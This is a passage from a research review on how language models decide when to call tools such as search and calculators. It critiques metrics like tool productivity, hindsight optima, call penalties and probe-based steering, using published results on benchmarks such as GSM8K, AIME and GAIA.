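In a further test, Wu and colleagues gave the models a budget of $10,000 for 500 questions. The prompt stated the budget, the price per call, and how many questions the model had answered and calls it had made so far. At $50 per call, for example, the model could afford 200 searches. One version of the prompt also stated how many calls remained, while the other left the model to work this out.

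Most models made fewer calls as the price per call rose, but they still regularly exceeded the budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed closest to it. No model controlled its spending when the prompt didn't state how many calls remained. The calls made within the budget also produced much less gain than the best possible selection of calls would have.

The comparison with the best selection is harsh. It compares only a model's first calls, up to the limit, with calls on the questions that turned out to benefit most. A model that receives one question at a time has no information about later questions, so it may use its last search before reaching one that would benefit more. Even with perfect estimates of how much each question would benefit, it would usually fall short of this standard.

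Instead of letting the models choose when to search, Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier for each open model to predict the need for a call from the model's internal activations, much as Cheng and colleagues did with their probe. They ranked all the questions by predicted need and made calls only for those at the top. With GPT-OSS on the entity task, this method scored 0.76 by searching for 72% of the entities, the same score as searching for all of them. Searching for a random 72% would give about 0.72.

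The advantage was smaller under a tight budget. When searches were allowed for 40% of entities, Gemma3-27B scored 0.71 with the classifier's choices and 0.67 with the first calls it chose itself. Gemma chose to search for 92% of the entities, so its first calls were close to a random selection, which would score about 0.68. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which was more selective, scored 0.79 with the classifier's choices and 0.77 with its own. The classifier also had the benefit of ranking the whole set at once.

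When calls are free, predicting whether a model needs a tool can be the wrong goal. GPT-OSS got every product right when it decided for itself whether to use the calculator, which it called for 61% of them. When the classifier decided instead, the call rate fell to 4% and the score to 0.91. Saving those calls is worth the lower score only if each call costs more than about 16% of the value of a correct answer, and this calculator costs nothing. On GSM-Hard, the classifier made Mistral use the calculator more often, and Mistral's score fell from 0.51 to 0.43. Mistral needed help with many of those problems, but it used the calculator badly. The researchers also trained classifiers to predict utility directly, but the gains were small and inconsistent. Such a classifier has to anticipate what the tool will return and what the model will do with it.

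### A hindsight optimum rises with noise

The last column of the entity table takes the better of two observed scores for each question, so noise inflates it. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, with or without a tool, and the two runs are independent. At least one run is correct 75% of the time, so the "optimum" is 75%, even though no method of choosing between the conditions in advance could do better than 50%.

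The effect grows with the gap between the two scores, because the larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap. GPT-5.5's scores average 0.855, so an optimum of 0.94 means its two descriptions of an entity differed by 0.17 on average. Two no-tool descriptions of the same entity that differed by that much would produce the same optimum.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their optimum "observes both realized outcomes" and is therefore an upper bound, not a deployable policy. They still treat the gap between this optimum and the optional-tool score as evidence that models choose badly, but part of that gap may be noise. To remove this bias, an experimenter can use one pair of runs to choose the better condition for each question and a fresh pair to score that choice. In the coin-flip example, the optimum then drops to 50%.

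The calculator results are clearer. On the squares of long numbers, GPT-OSS scored 0.11 without the calculator and 1.00 when forced to call it. The optimum of 1.00 is therefore not overstated, since a model can reach it by always calling the calculator.

### One number for accuracy and calls

Researchers often want a single score that combines accuracy with the number of calls. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, proposed tool productivity, the number of correct answers divided by the total number of tool calls over the whole test. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly with 60 calls scores 1.5. A model that answers only 50 correctly but makes 5 calls scores 10, even if 40 more correct answers would be worth far more than avoiding 55 calls.

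Productivity rises without limit as calls become rare, and it is undefined for a model that makes no calls. *AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) reports on a 7B model that, after training to save calls, averaged 0.02 calls per question on GSM8K with 92.8% accuracy. A version trained without that goal averaged 0.83 calls with 91.0% accuracy. The first model's productivity is about 42 times as high, but the factor could be anywhere from about 34 to 56 because the reported 0.02 could be rounded from any value between 0.015 and 0.025.

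Productivity can rise even when accuracy falls. In a comparison that Fang and Sun quote, Wang and colleagues' training method lowered a small model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 23.3% to 20.0%, or from seven correct answers to six. It also halved the number of calls, so productivity rose by 80%. Wang and colleagues' headline result is that their method cuts calls by up to 68.3% and raises productivity by up to 215.4%. At constant accuracy, a 68.3% cut in calls would by itself raise productivity by about 215%, so the productivity figure probably just reflects the cut in calls.

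Rewarding efficiency in training can push a model to make almost no calls, which can inflate this ratio. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, rebuilt the same method for a 27B model, and the model's calls fell to 0.01 per attempt. They therefore evaluated an earlier version, which solved 52.1% of the tasks in GAIA, the test of general assistants, with 5.57 calls per task. A model making 0.01 calls per task would have more than ten times that version's productivity even if it solved only 1% of the tasks.

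Other measures have related problems. The "Efficiency" score in *Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning* (2025) divides each question's score by its number of calls and then averages the results, so one question answered without a call makes the average undefined. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) judges a call in a pass/fail task by whether its effect is positive or negative. This avoids the division, but it amounts to the break-even rule with a price of zero.

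Ye and colleagues use a measure that works at zero calls. They multiply the success rate by 1 − (calls per question)/20, where 20 is the most calls a run may contain. This formula sets an exchange rate between calls and success. For a model with a 39.8% success rate and 3.42 calls per question, saving one call counts as much as gaining 2.4 points of success. That figure would be 4.8 points if the model's success rate were twice as high, and only 0.4 points if the cap were 100 calls instead of 20. None of these values depends on what a call costs. Ye and colleagues point out the exchange rate and base their main conclusions on the success rate and the number of calls separately.

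### Plotting accuracy against calls

Plotting accuracy against calls per question, with one point for each system or setting, avoids having to fix how much accuracy a call is worth. A reader can discard any point if another is at least as accurate with no more calls, then choose among the rest according to how they weigh accuracy against calls. Ye and colleagues make such a plot for versions of Qwen3.5-9B on 165 GAIA questions, averaged over three runs.

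| Version | Success rate | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.2% | 8.26 |
| Untrained, with a call budget in the prompt | 35.4% | 8.50 |
| Trained with Wang and colleagues' method | 40.6% | 5.01 |
| CARE-PO, high-effort setting | 43.8% | 4.44 |
| CARE-PO, low-effort setting | 39.8% | 3.42 |

The high-effort setting beats the first three rows on both measures, so the choice is between the two CARE-PO settings. The high setting's success rate is 4.0 points higher than the low setting's, but it makes 1.02 more calls. At one cent per call, the high setting is the better choice if a correct answer is worth more than about 26 cents. That threshold is approximate because the low setting's success rate had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs.

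An experimenter can also draw a curve for a single model by varying the limit on its calls. Fang and Sun capped runs at zero to four calls. With no calls allowed, their 7B model, trained with a penalty for calls, scored 4.8 points higher on AIME 2024 than the version trained without one. The productivity ratio can't be used to measure this difference.

However, a curve produced by capping calls can understate what a model could achieve with few calls. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) notes that a small fixed budget can cut off a valid solution that needs several steps. A model that plans for four calls and loses the last two may do worse than if it had planned for two.

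### When frequent calls pay

When a tool is exact and takes few resources to call, the break-even gain is close to zero, so a model can reasonably call it on almost every question. Four of the open models that Wu and colleagues tested scored between 0.42 and 0.90 on the multiplication questions without a calculator, and 1.00 when they had to use it every time. The scores without the calculator are probably too low, because a limit of 512 tokens leaves little room for long multiplication. GPT-5.5 scored 0.99 without the calculator under the same limit, so using it could raise the score by at most 0.01.

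Still, an exact tool does not help every model. On GSM-Hard, where the model has to work out what to calculate, six of the seven models did worse when forced to call a calculator than without it. In *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, Talio and Celi (2026) gave models the formulas and patient values for medical calculations and had them write Python instead of doing the arithmetic themselves. Accuracy rose from 83.5% to 90.5% for a 32B model. For a 7B model it rose from 72.0% to 75.3%, but the confidence interval for the gain includes zero. Both gains are below the 10 points in the first example, but a smaller gain can justify a call here because running a few lines of code costs far less than a cent and a wrong dose can cost far more than a dollar.

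A call can also be worth making as a check. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 sums right and checks them all with a calculator that catches every mistake. 95 of the calls change nothing, and a study of redundant calls would count most of them as waste. But the model does not know beforehand which five sums are wrong. If each correct answer is worth ten cents, checking all of them pays as long as a check costs less than half a cent. Ye and colleagues class the re-checking of a confirmed result as a wasted call. That is reasonable for a second check with the same tool, but not for the first, which may find an error.

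Calling tools often does not by itself show skill. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that the strongest agents reasoned for longer and made fewer calls, more than 70% of which succeeded. This is a correlation, and better models may need less help from tools.

The case for tools looks strong in an arithmetic experiment from *Doing Less with More* (Garimella, Srivastava and Sheth, 2026). Small models attempted 1,000 short expressions, such as 78 × (186 − 172), first without tools and then with tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. The best score was 99.9% with tools and 92.9% without them.

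The 99.9% and 92.9% figures come from different models. Qwen3.5-4B scored 99.9% with tools but has no score without them because it often exceeded the 30-second limit. Granite4-3B scored 92.9% without tools and 98.0% with them, so the best comparison within one model is a gain of 5.1 points. With tools, Granite took about a second longer per expression, or about 19 seconds of extra waiting for each additional correct answer.

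The other three models tested both with and without tools did worse with them. Llama3.2-3B fell from 74.3% to 21.2%, mostly because it called the tools and then replied in a sentence when the scorer accepted only a number. Phi4-mini made no calls but still fell from 81.8% to 66.3%, another case in which offering a tool, or the prompt that came with it, changed the answers.

Garimella and colleagues also ran the expressions through a plain Python function, which got all of them right in about 7 millionths of a second each. Qwen with tools took 6.8 seconds, almost a million times as long. The function's task is easier because the expressions are already in a form that Python can evaluate, which a user's question usually is not. When the input is in that form, a developer can skip both the language model and the tool call.

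## Testing whether calls were needed by removing them

The most direct way to test whether a model needs its tool calls is to remove some of them and compare its accuracy on the same questions. The removed calls were unnecessary if the model is just as accurate without them, and at least some were needed if accuracy falls. Experimenters have removed calls by changing the prompt, steering the model as it begins its answer, and training it further.

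Matching the old accuracy with fewer calls after training shows that the dropped calls were unnecessary only if nothing else about the model has changed. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right with 80 calculator calls, and after more training it gets 80 right with 30. The 50 dropped calls may have been useless. But if the model's score without a calculator also rose from 60 to 70, training has taught it to do some sums that it used to need the calculator for. The new model doesn't need the 50 calls, but the old one may have needed some of them.

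Running both versions without tools would reveal the difference. *PRIOR* (2026), a study of how training affects tool use, does this for each version of its models, using the same 6,431 questions and settings. This check matters because training can change a model's ability a lot. When Qian and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on maths solutions that used no tools, its accuracy without tools fell from 53% to 41%.

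### Asking the model to call less

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* introduced When2Tool, a benchmark that tests how models decide whether to call a tool. It has 18 environments, each with its own tools and questions. Some test the model on sums that may be too large for it, others on facts it may not know, and others on procedures with many steps. Three of the environments chain together three dependent steps.

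Every environment has easy, medium and hard questions. An easy question might ask for 20 + 20, the capital of France or the output of a one-line program. A hard one might ask for the product of two numbers in the billions, a fact about an invented organisation that exists only in the tool's database, or the result of following a loop for 111 steps.

Six open models from the Qwen3 and Llama families answered the 2,700 test questions under five prompts, three times each. One prompt required tool use, and the default gave no instruction. The other three told the model to use tools only if necessary, to use them sparingly because they were expensive, or not to use them at all. The last prompt did not produce a true no-tool run because the tools were still available. Under it, Qwen3-32B made 451 calls on the 2,250 unchained questions, compared with 2,404 by default.

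The benchmark's main measure is the accuracy lost per saved call:

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (calls per question before − calls per question after).

Switching Qwen3-4B-Instruct from the default prompt to the "use sparingly" prompt lowered its accuracy on medium questions by 20.7 points and reduced its calls by 0.86 per question, a loss of 24.1 points per call removed. The loss per call removed was 17.3 points on easy questions and 42.4 on hard ones, about two and a half times as large.

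Even 17.3 points is a large loss, so the model needed many of the calls it went without on easy questions. Questions labeled easy can still be hard for a smaller model. Without tools, Qwen3-4B got 74.4% of them right, but Qwen3-1.7B got only 37.0%.

Other models made fewer calls under the same prompt without losing accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B made 22% fewer calls and its accuracy rose by 1.1 points, while Llama-3.1-8B made 23% fewer and gained 2 points. For these two models, the calls they skipped would, on balance, not have helped or would have slightly reduced accuracy.

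The result also depends on the task. On the chained questions, the "use sparingly" prompt cut Qwen3-4B's calls from 1,719 to 83, and accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.6%. On the unchained questions, the same prompt lowered its accuracy by 18.5 points. Perhaps the chained questions led the model to write out its working, but the paper does not test this.

The ratio of accuracy lost to calls saved is unreliable when a prompt saves very few calls. The "only if necessary" prompt saved an average of 0.04 calls per hard question and lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, or 44 points per call saved. A slightly different call count would change that figure considerably, so a study should report the changes in accuracy and calls as well as their ratio.

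Some of the paper's worked examples have wrong answers. For example, one coded word listed as CIPHER decodes to CLIENT. But the best models score about 94% with tools, so such errors are probably rare in the test itself.

### Predicting which calls to skip

The prompts removed calls largely regardless of whether the model needed them. To remove calls more selectively, the same team trained a linear probe on each model's internal activations, as Cheng and colleagues did, and as Wu and colleagues did with their classifier. The team's training labels recorded whether the model had answered each question correctly without tools.

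The probes were trained on 900 questions and tested on 2,250 new ones, where their AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.96. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random question that needs a tool higher than a random one that does not, so guessing would give 0.5.

The steering method, Probe&Prefill, works in three steps:

1. The model reads the question, and the probe estimates the probability that it needs a tool.
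2. The software compares this estimate with a threshold.
3. It starts the model's answer with a short sentence, which states either that no tool is needed or that one is. The model continues from there and may still do the opposite.

Raising the threshold removes more calls, starting with those the probe scores as least necessary. The table shows the effect on Qwen3-4B, which by default got 89.2% right with 2,118 calls. The last column is calculated from the other two.

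| Threshold | Accuracy | Calls on 2,250 questions | Points lost per saved call, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.1% | 2,216 | |
| 0.3 | 90.4% | 1,707 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 88.5% | 1,309 | 11 |
| 0.7 | 84.8% | 1,026 | 29 |
| 0.9 | 74.7% | 657 | 62 |

Removing the first few hundred calls barely reduced accuracy, but removing the last few hundred reduced it a lot. If a call costs one cent and a correct answer is worth ten, a call breaks even when it raises the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points, so a developer would stop at a threshold of 0.3 or a little below 0.5.

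At 0.5, the six models made 38% fewer calls on average and lost 1.7 points of accuracy. The paper's abstract reports a 48% cut, but its call counts for the six models give 38%. The 48% seems to be a mistake, because 0.48 is the average number of calls saved per question. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points on easy questions, 3.4 on medium ones and 0.8 on hard ones. This breakdown is better evidence than an overall average because it shows that accuracy on hard questions was not sacrificed to save calls on easy ones.

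The average loss includes a fall of 9.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B and a rise of 5.2 for Llama-3.3-70B. The probe's choices explain little of either change. The larger model scored between 88% and 89% and made 2,800 to 3,000 calls at every threshold, so its improvement seems to come from having an opening sentence at all. The smaller model had already lost about 10 points at the lowest threshold. It lost nothing at that threshold when the software imposed the format of a call or an answer instead of adding a sentence, so much of its loss probably came from the sentence rather than from missing calls.

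It is also unclear what the probes detect. They work within each difficulty level, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.95 for Qwen3-4B, so they do more than separate easy questions from hard ones. But each level mixes many kinds of task, and a probe could learn which kinds the model usually fails. The paper acknowledges that its probes may depend on surface cues. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) notes that the labels record whether a model needs a tool, not whether it calls one too often in practice.

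A further test used 250 real search questions from HotpotQA. Probe&Prefill cut Qwen3-4B's searches from 802 to 404, and accuracy rose from 26.0% to 28.8%. The gain is probably overstated, because the paper reports the best of five thresholds, chosen on the same test questions. The prompt that made tool use mandatory did almost as well, cutting searches to 367 with accuracy unchanged at 26.0%. The prompt result is therefore enough, without a probe, to show that at least half of the default searches were unnecessary.

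### Training on examples of when to call

Qian and colleagues trained five open models on solutions that include, at each step, a reason for using or not using a tool. They report that tool use fell by 24% compared with the same models before training, when they were given tools through a prompt. They also report a relative performance increase of more than 37%, but this is measured against a different baseline, the best of several, some of which had no tools.

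Both figures also average over three very different kinds of question. The table breaks them down, using changes calculated from the published scores.

| Questions | Change in calls | Change in score over the best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | −65% | +7% |
| Facts that change over time | −40% | +16% |
| Vague requests from users | +33% | +58%, +79% and +26% on three measures |

Most of the improvement came from the vague requests, where the models made more calls. The main tool for these requests lets the model ask the user a question, and the answers contain preferences that no model could otherwise know. Mistral-Nemo, for instance, went from 1.80 calls per request to 3.34, and the share of the most important missing details it recovered rose from 31% to 78%. This improvement came from correcting underuse, so it does not show that a model can do better with fewer calls.

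The maths results are a fairer removal test if we compare each model with its earlier version with tools. Calls fell by 65% and accuracy rose by 3.1 points on average, so most of the calls were unnecessary. The exception was Mistral-Small, which made half as many calls and lost 6.25 points, or 25 of the 400 questions.

Models sometimes made fewer calls but still made an unneeded call on about as many questions. Llama-3.1-8B's calls per maths question fell from 1.93 to 0.88, but its overuse rate stayed at about 35%. It mostly stopped making several calls on the same question.

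### Rewarding correct answers, with and without a price on calls

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem several times, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. A reward based only on the final answer doesn't penalize tool calls, so the number of calls can grow if they help even slightly.

Zeng and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen2.5-7B. Its tool-call turns on AIME problems rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per question. They then continued training with the penalty of 0.05 per call described earlier. In a separate preference-training experiment, they collected pairs of attempts at the same GSM8K problem, one with very few calls and one with many, and trained the model to prefer the attempt with few calls.

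The table gives accuracy in percent, with tool-call turns per question in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7 (1.5) | 10.4 (1.4) | 2.9 (1.5) |
| Rewarded for correct answers only | 92.3 (2.2) | 40.0 (4.5) | 23.3 (8.6) |
| Then with the penalty | 92.4 (0.3) | 35.8 (2.3) | 24.2 (2.5) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 91.4 (1.0) | 23.3 (1.4) | 15.0 (1.4) |
| Rewarded for correct answers only | 94.1 (0.5) | 56.9 (3.2) | 54.7 (4.1) |
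| Then with the penalty | 94.9 (0.1) | 59.2 (1.5) | 53.3 (1.7) |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.1 (2.2) | 43.3 (1.9) | 26.7 (1.2) |
| After preference training | 89.6 (1.6) | 33.3 (1.4) | 33.3 (1.5) |
| ReTool-32B | 87.3 (2.5) | 50.0 (3.1) | 36.7 (3.1) |
| After preference training | 94.2 (0.5) | 53.3 (1.2) | 43.3 (2.5) |

The clearest result is on GSM8K, where the penalty cut the 7B model's turns from 2.2 to 0.3 without reducing accuracy. With 1,319 questions, a loss of even a few points would have shown. After this training, the model needed very few calls on easy maths.

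On AIME, the penalty changed accuracy by between −4.2 and +2.3 points. With 30 questions, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of roughly four to seven points, so none of these changes is distinguishable from zero, and a real loss of several points could have gone unnoticed. The penalty did greatly reduce the number of turns, but the AIME scores are too imprecise to show that it did so without lowering accuracy.

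The preference-training scores are even weaker evidence. All eight AIME scores are multiples of 1/30, which would be very unlikely if they were averages over eight runs, so they probably come from single runs. If so, Qwen3-8B's loss of 10 points on AIME 2024 amounts to three questions, and its gain on AIME 2025 amounts to two.

Its 3.5-point gain on GSM8K is more reliable, but smaller than the unexplained gap between Zeng and colleagues' two sets of results for this model. Even after preference training, the model was less accurate and made more calls than the untrained model did in the first set.

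Results in an appendix give another reason to doubt the penalty. The appendix describes three more versions of the 7B model, trained with different numbers of attempts per problem, as trials of the balanced reward. They averaged 4.7 to 5.1 turns over the three tests, compared with 1.7 for the version in the table. If these versions were trained with the penalty, it hardly reduced their calls. If they were not, longer training without the penalty gave higher average accuracy than the penalty did.

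Tool calls can also fall when only correct answers are rewarded. The 32B model's turns on GSM8K fell by half under that reward. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a study of models that use tools on images, tool use fell almost to zero under standard reinforcement learning while accuracy improved. But final accuracy was lower when the experimenters withheld the tools from the start of training, so having them had apparently helped the model learn.

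More calls do not necessarily mean overuse. On AIME, the 7B model's accuracy rose along with its calls, and some of the extra calls probably helped. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), training on a number puzzle raised the average number of calls per run from less than one to about one, and accuracy also improved.

Zeng and colleagues argue that their models made more calls than a reasonable maximum, which they estimated from the calls in correct answers before reinforcement learning. But a model that has learned to solve harder problems may need more calls than it did before.

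Other studies of call penalties are also limited by small tests. Fang and Sun report 44.4% fewer calls and a gain of 6.6 points on AIME 2024, or about two questions. *Learning When Not to Act* found that a moderate penalty improved results but a very large one could reduce accuracy.

### When a stable score hides missing calls

A training method can remove needed calls along with useless ones without changing the average score. The low-effort setting that Ye and colleagues trained into a 9B model cut its calls on GAIA by 58.6% and left its success rate almost unchanged. A judge model classed 58% of the removed calls as repeats, 20% as bringing nothing new, and 21% as necessary, which is about one necessary call removed per question.

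The score could stay level partly because many of the removed calls came from runs that were already failing. Before training, 15.6% of runs used all 20 allowed calls, and almost all of those gave wrong answers. More than half of the reduction came from such runs. Removing calls from a failing run saves money but cannot lower the score, so a stable score is weak evidence that those calls were unnecessary. Better evidence is that the model made 57.5% fewer calls on the 37 questions it answered correctly in every run, both before and after training.

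The same model did worse on other tests after the training. On 500 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, which mostly require two linked facts, its success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2%. There were fewer useless calls to remove, and the training had also led the model to skip calls it needed.

To find missing calls, an experimenter can add calls instead of removing them. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) did this by adjusting a model's internal activations. When the adjustment brought the model to about one search per question, its accuracy on factual questions rose from 0.29 to 0.56. Rating whether each call was justified, as *PRIOR*'s judge does, would not reveal missing calls, because it leaves out the questions the model answered directly when a tool would have helped.

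### Removing one call at a time

An experimenter can also leave the model unchanged and delete one call from a finished run. *Small agents should know what their tools do* counts a call as unnecessary if replaying the run without it leads to the same final state with no new errors. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies the idea to searches by deleting one document from a list of results, keeping everything before that step identical and letting the agent continue.

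Removing calls from a run and replaying it avoids the problem that training changes the model's ability, but it can overstate how many calls the run could do without. If two searches return the same fact, deleting either one makes no difference, but deleting both may lose the answer. If the agent's behavior is partly random, it may also take a different path for reasons unrelated to the deletion, so each replay needs to be repeated.

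No one appears to have published a removal test on a current leading model by early December 2026. Ye and colleagues' November paper comes closest, but it tested models from the open Qwen3.5 family, released in February. *Argo-Bench* (2026), an October test of agents that work with company data, covers current models. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 197 and 250 model calls per task, compared with 82 for Claude Opus 5.5, and neither scored higher than Opus. However, these figures count calls to the model, not to tools, and they compare different models. Gemini may need more steps than Opus to reach its score, which can only be tested by removing some of Gemini's own calls.
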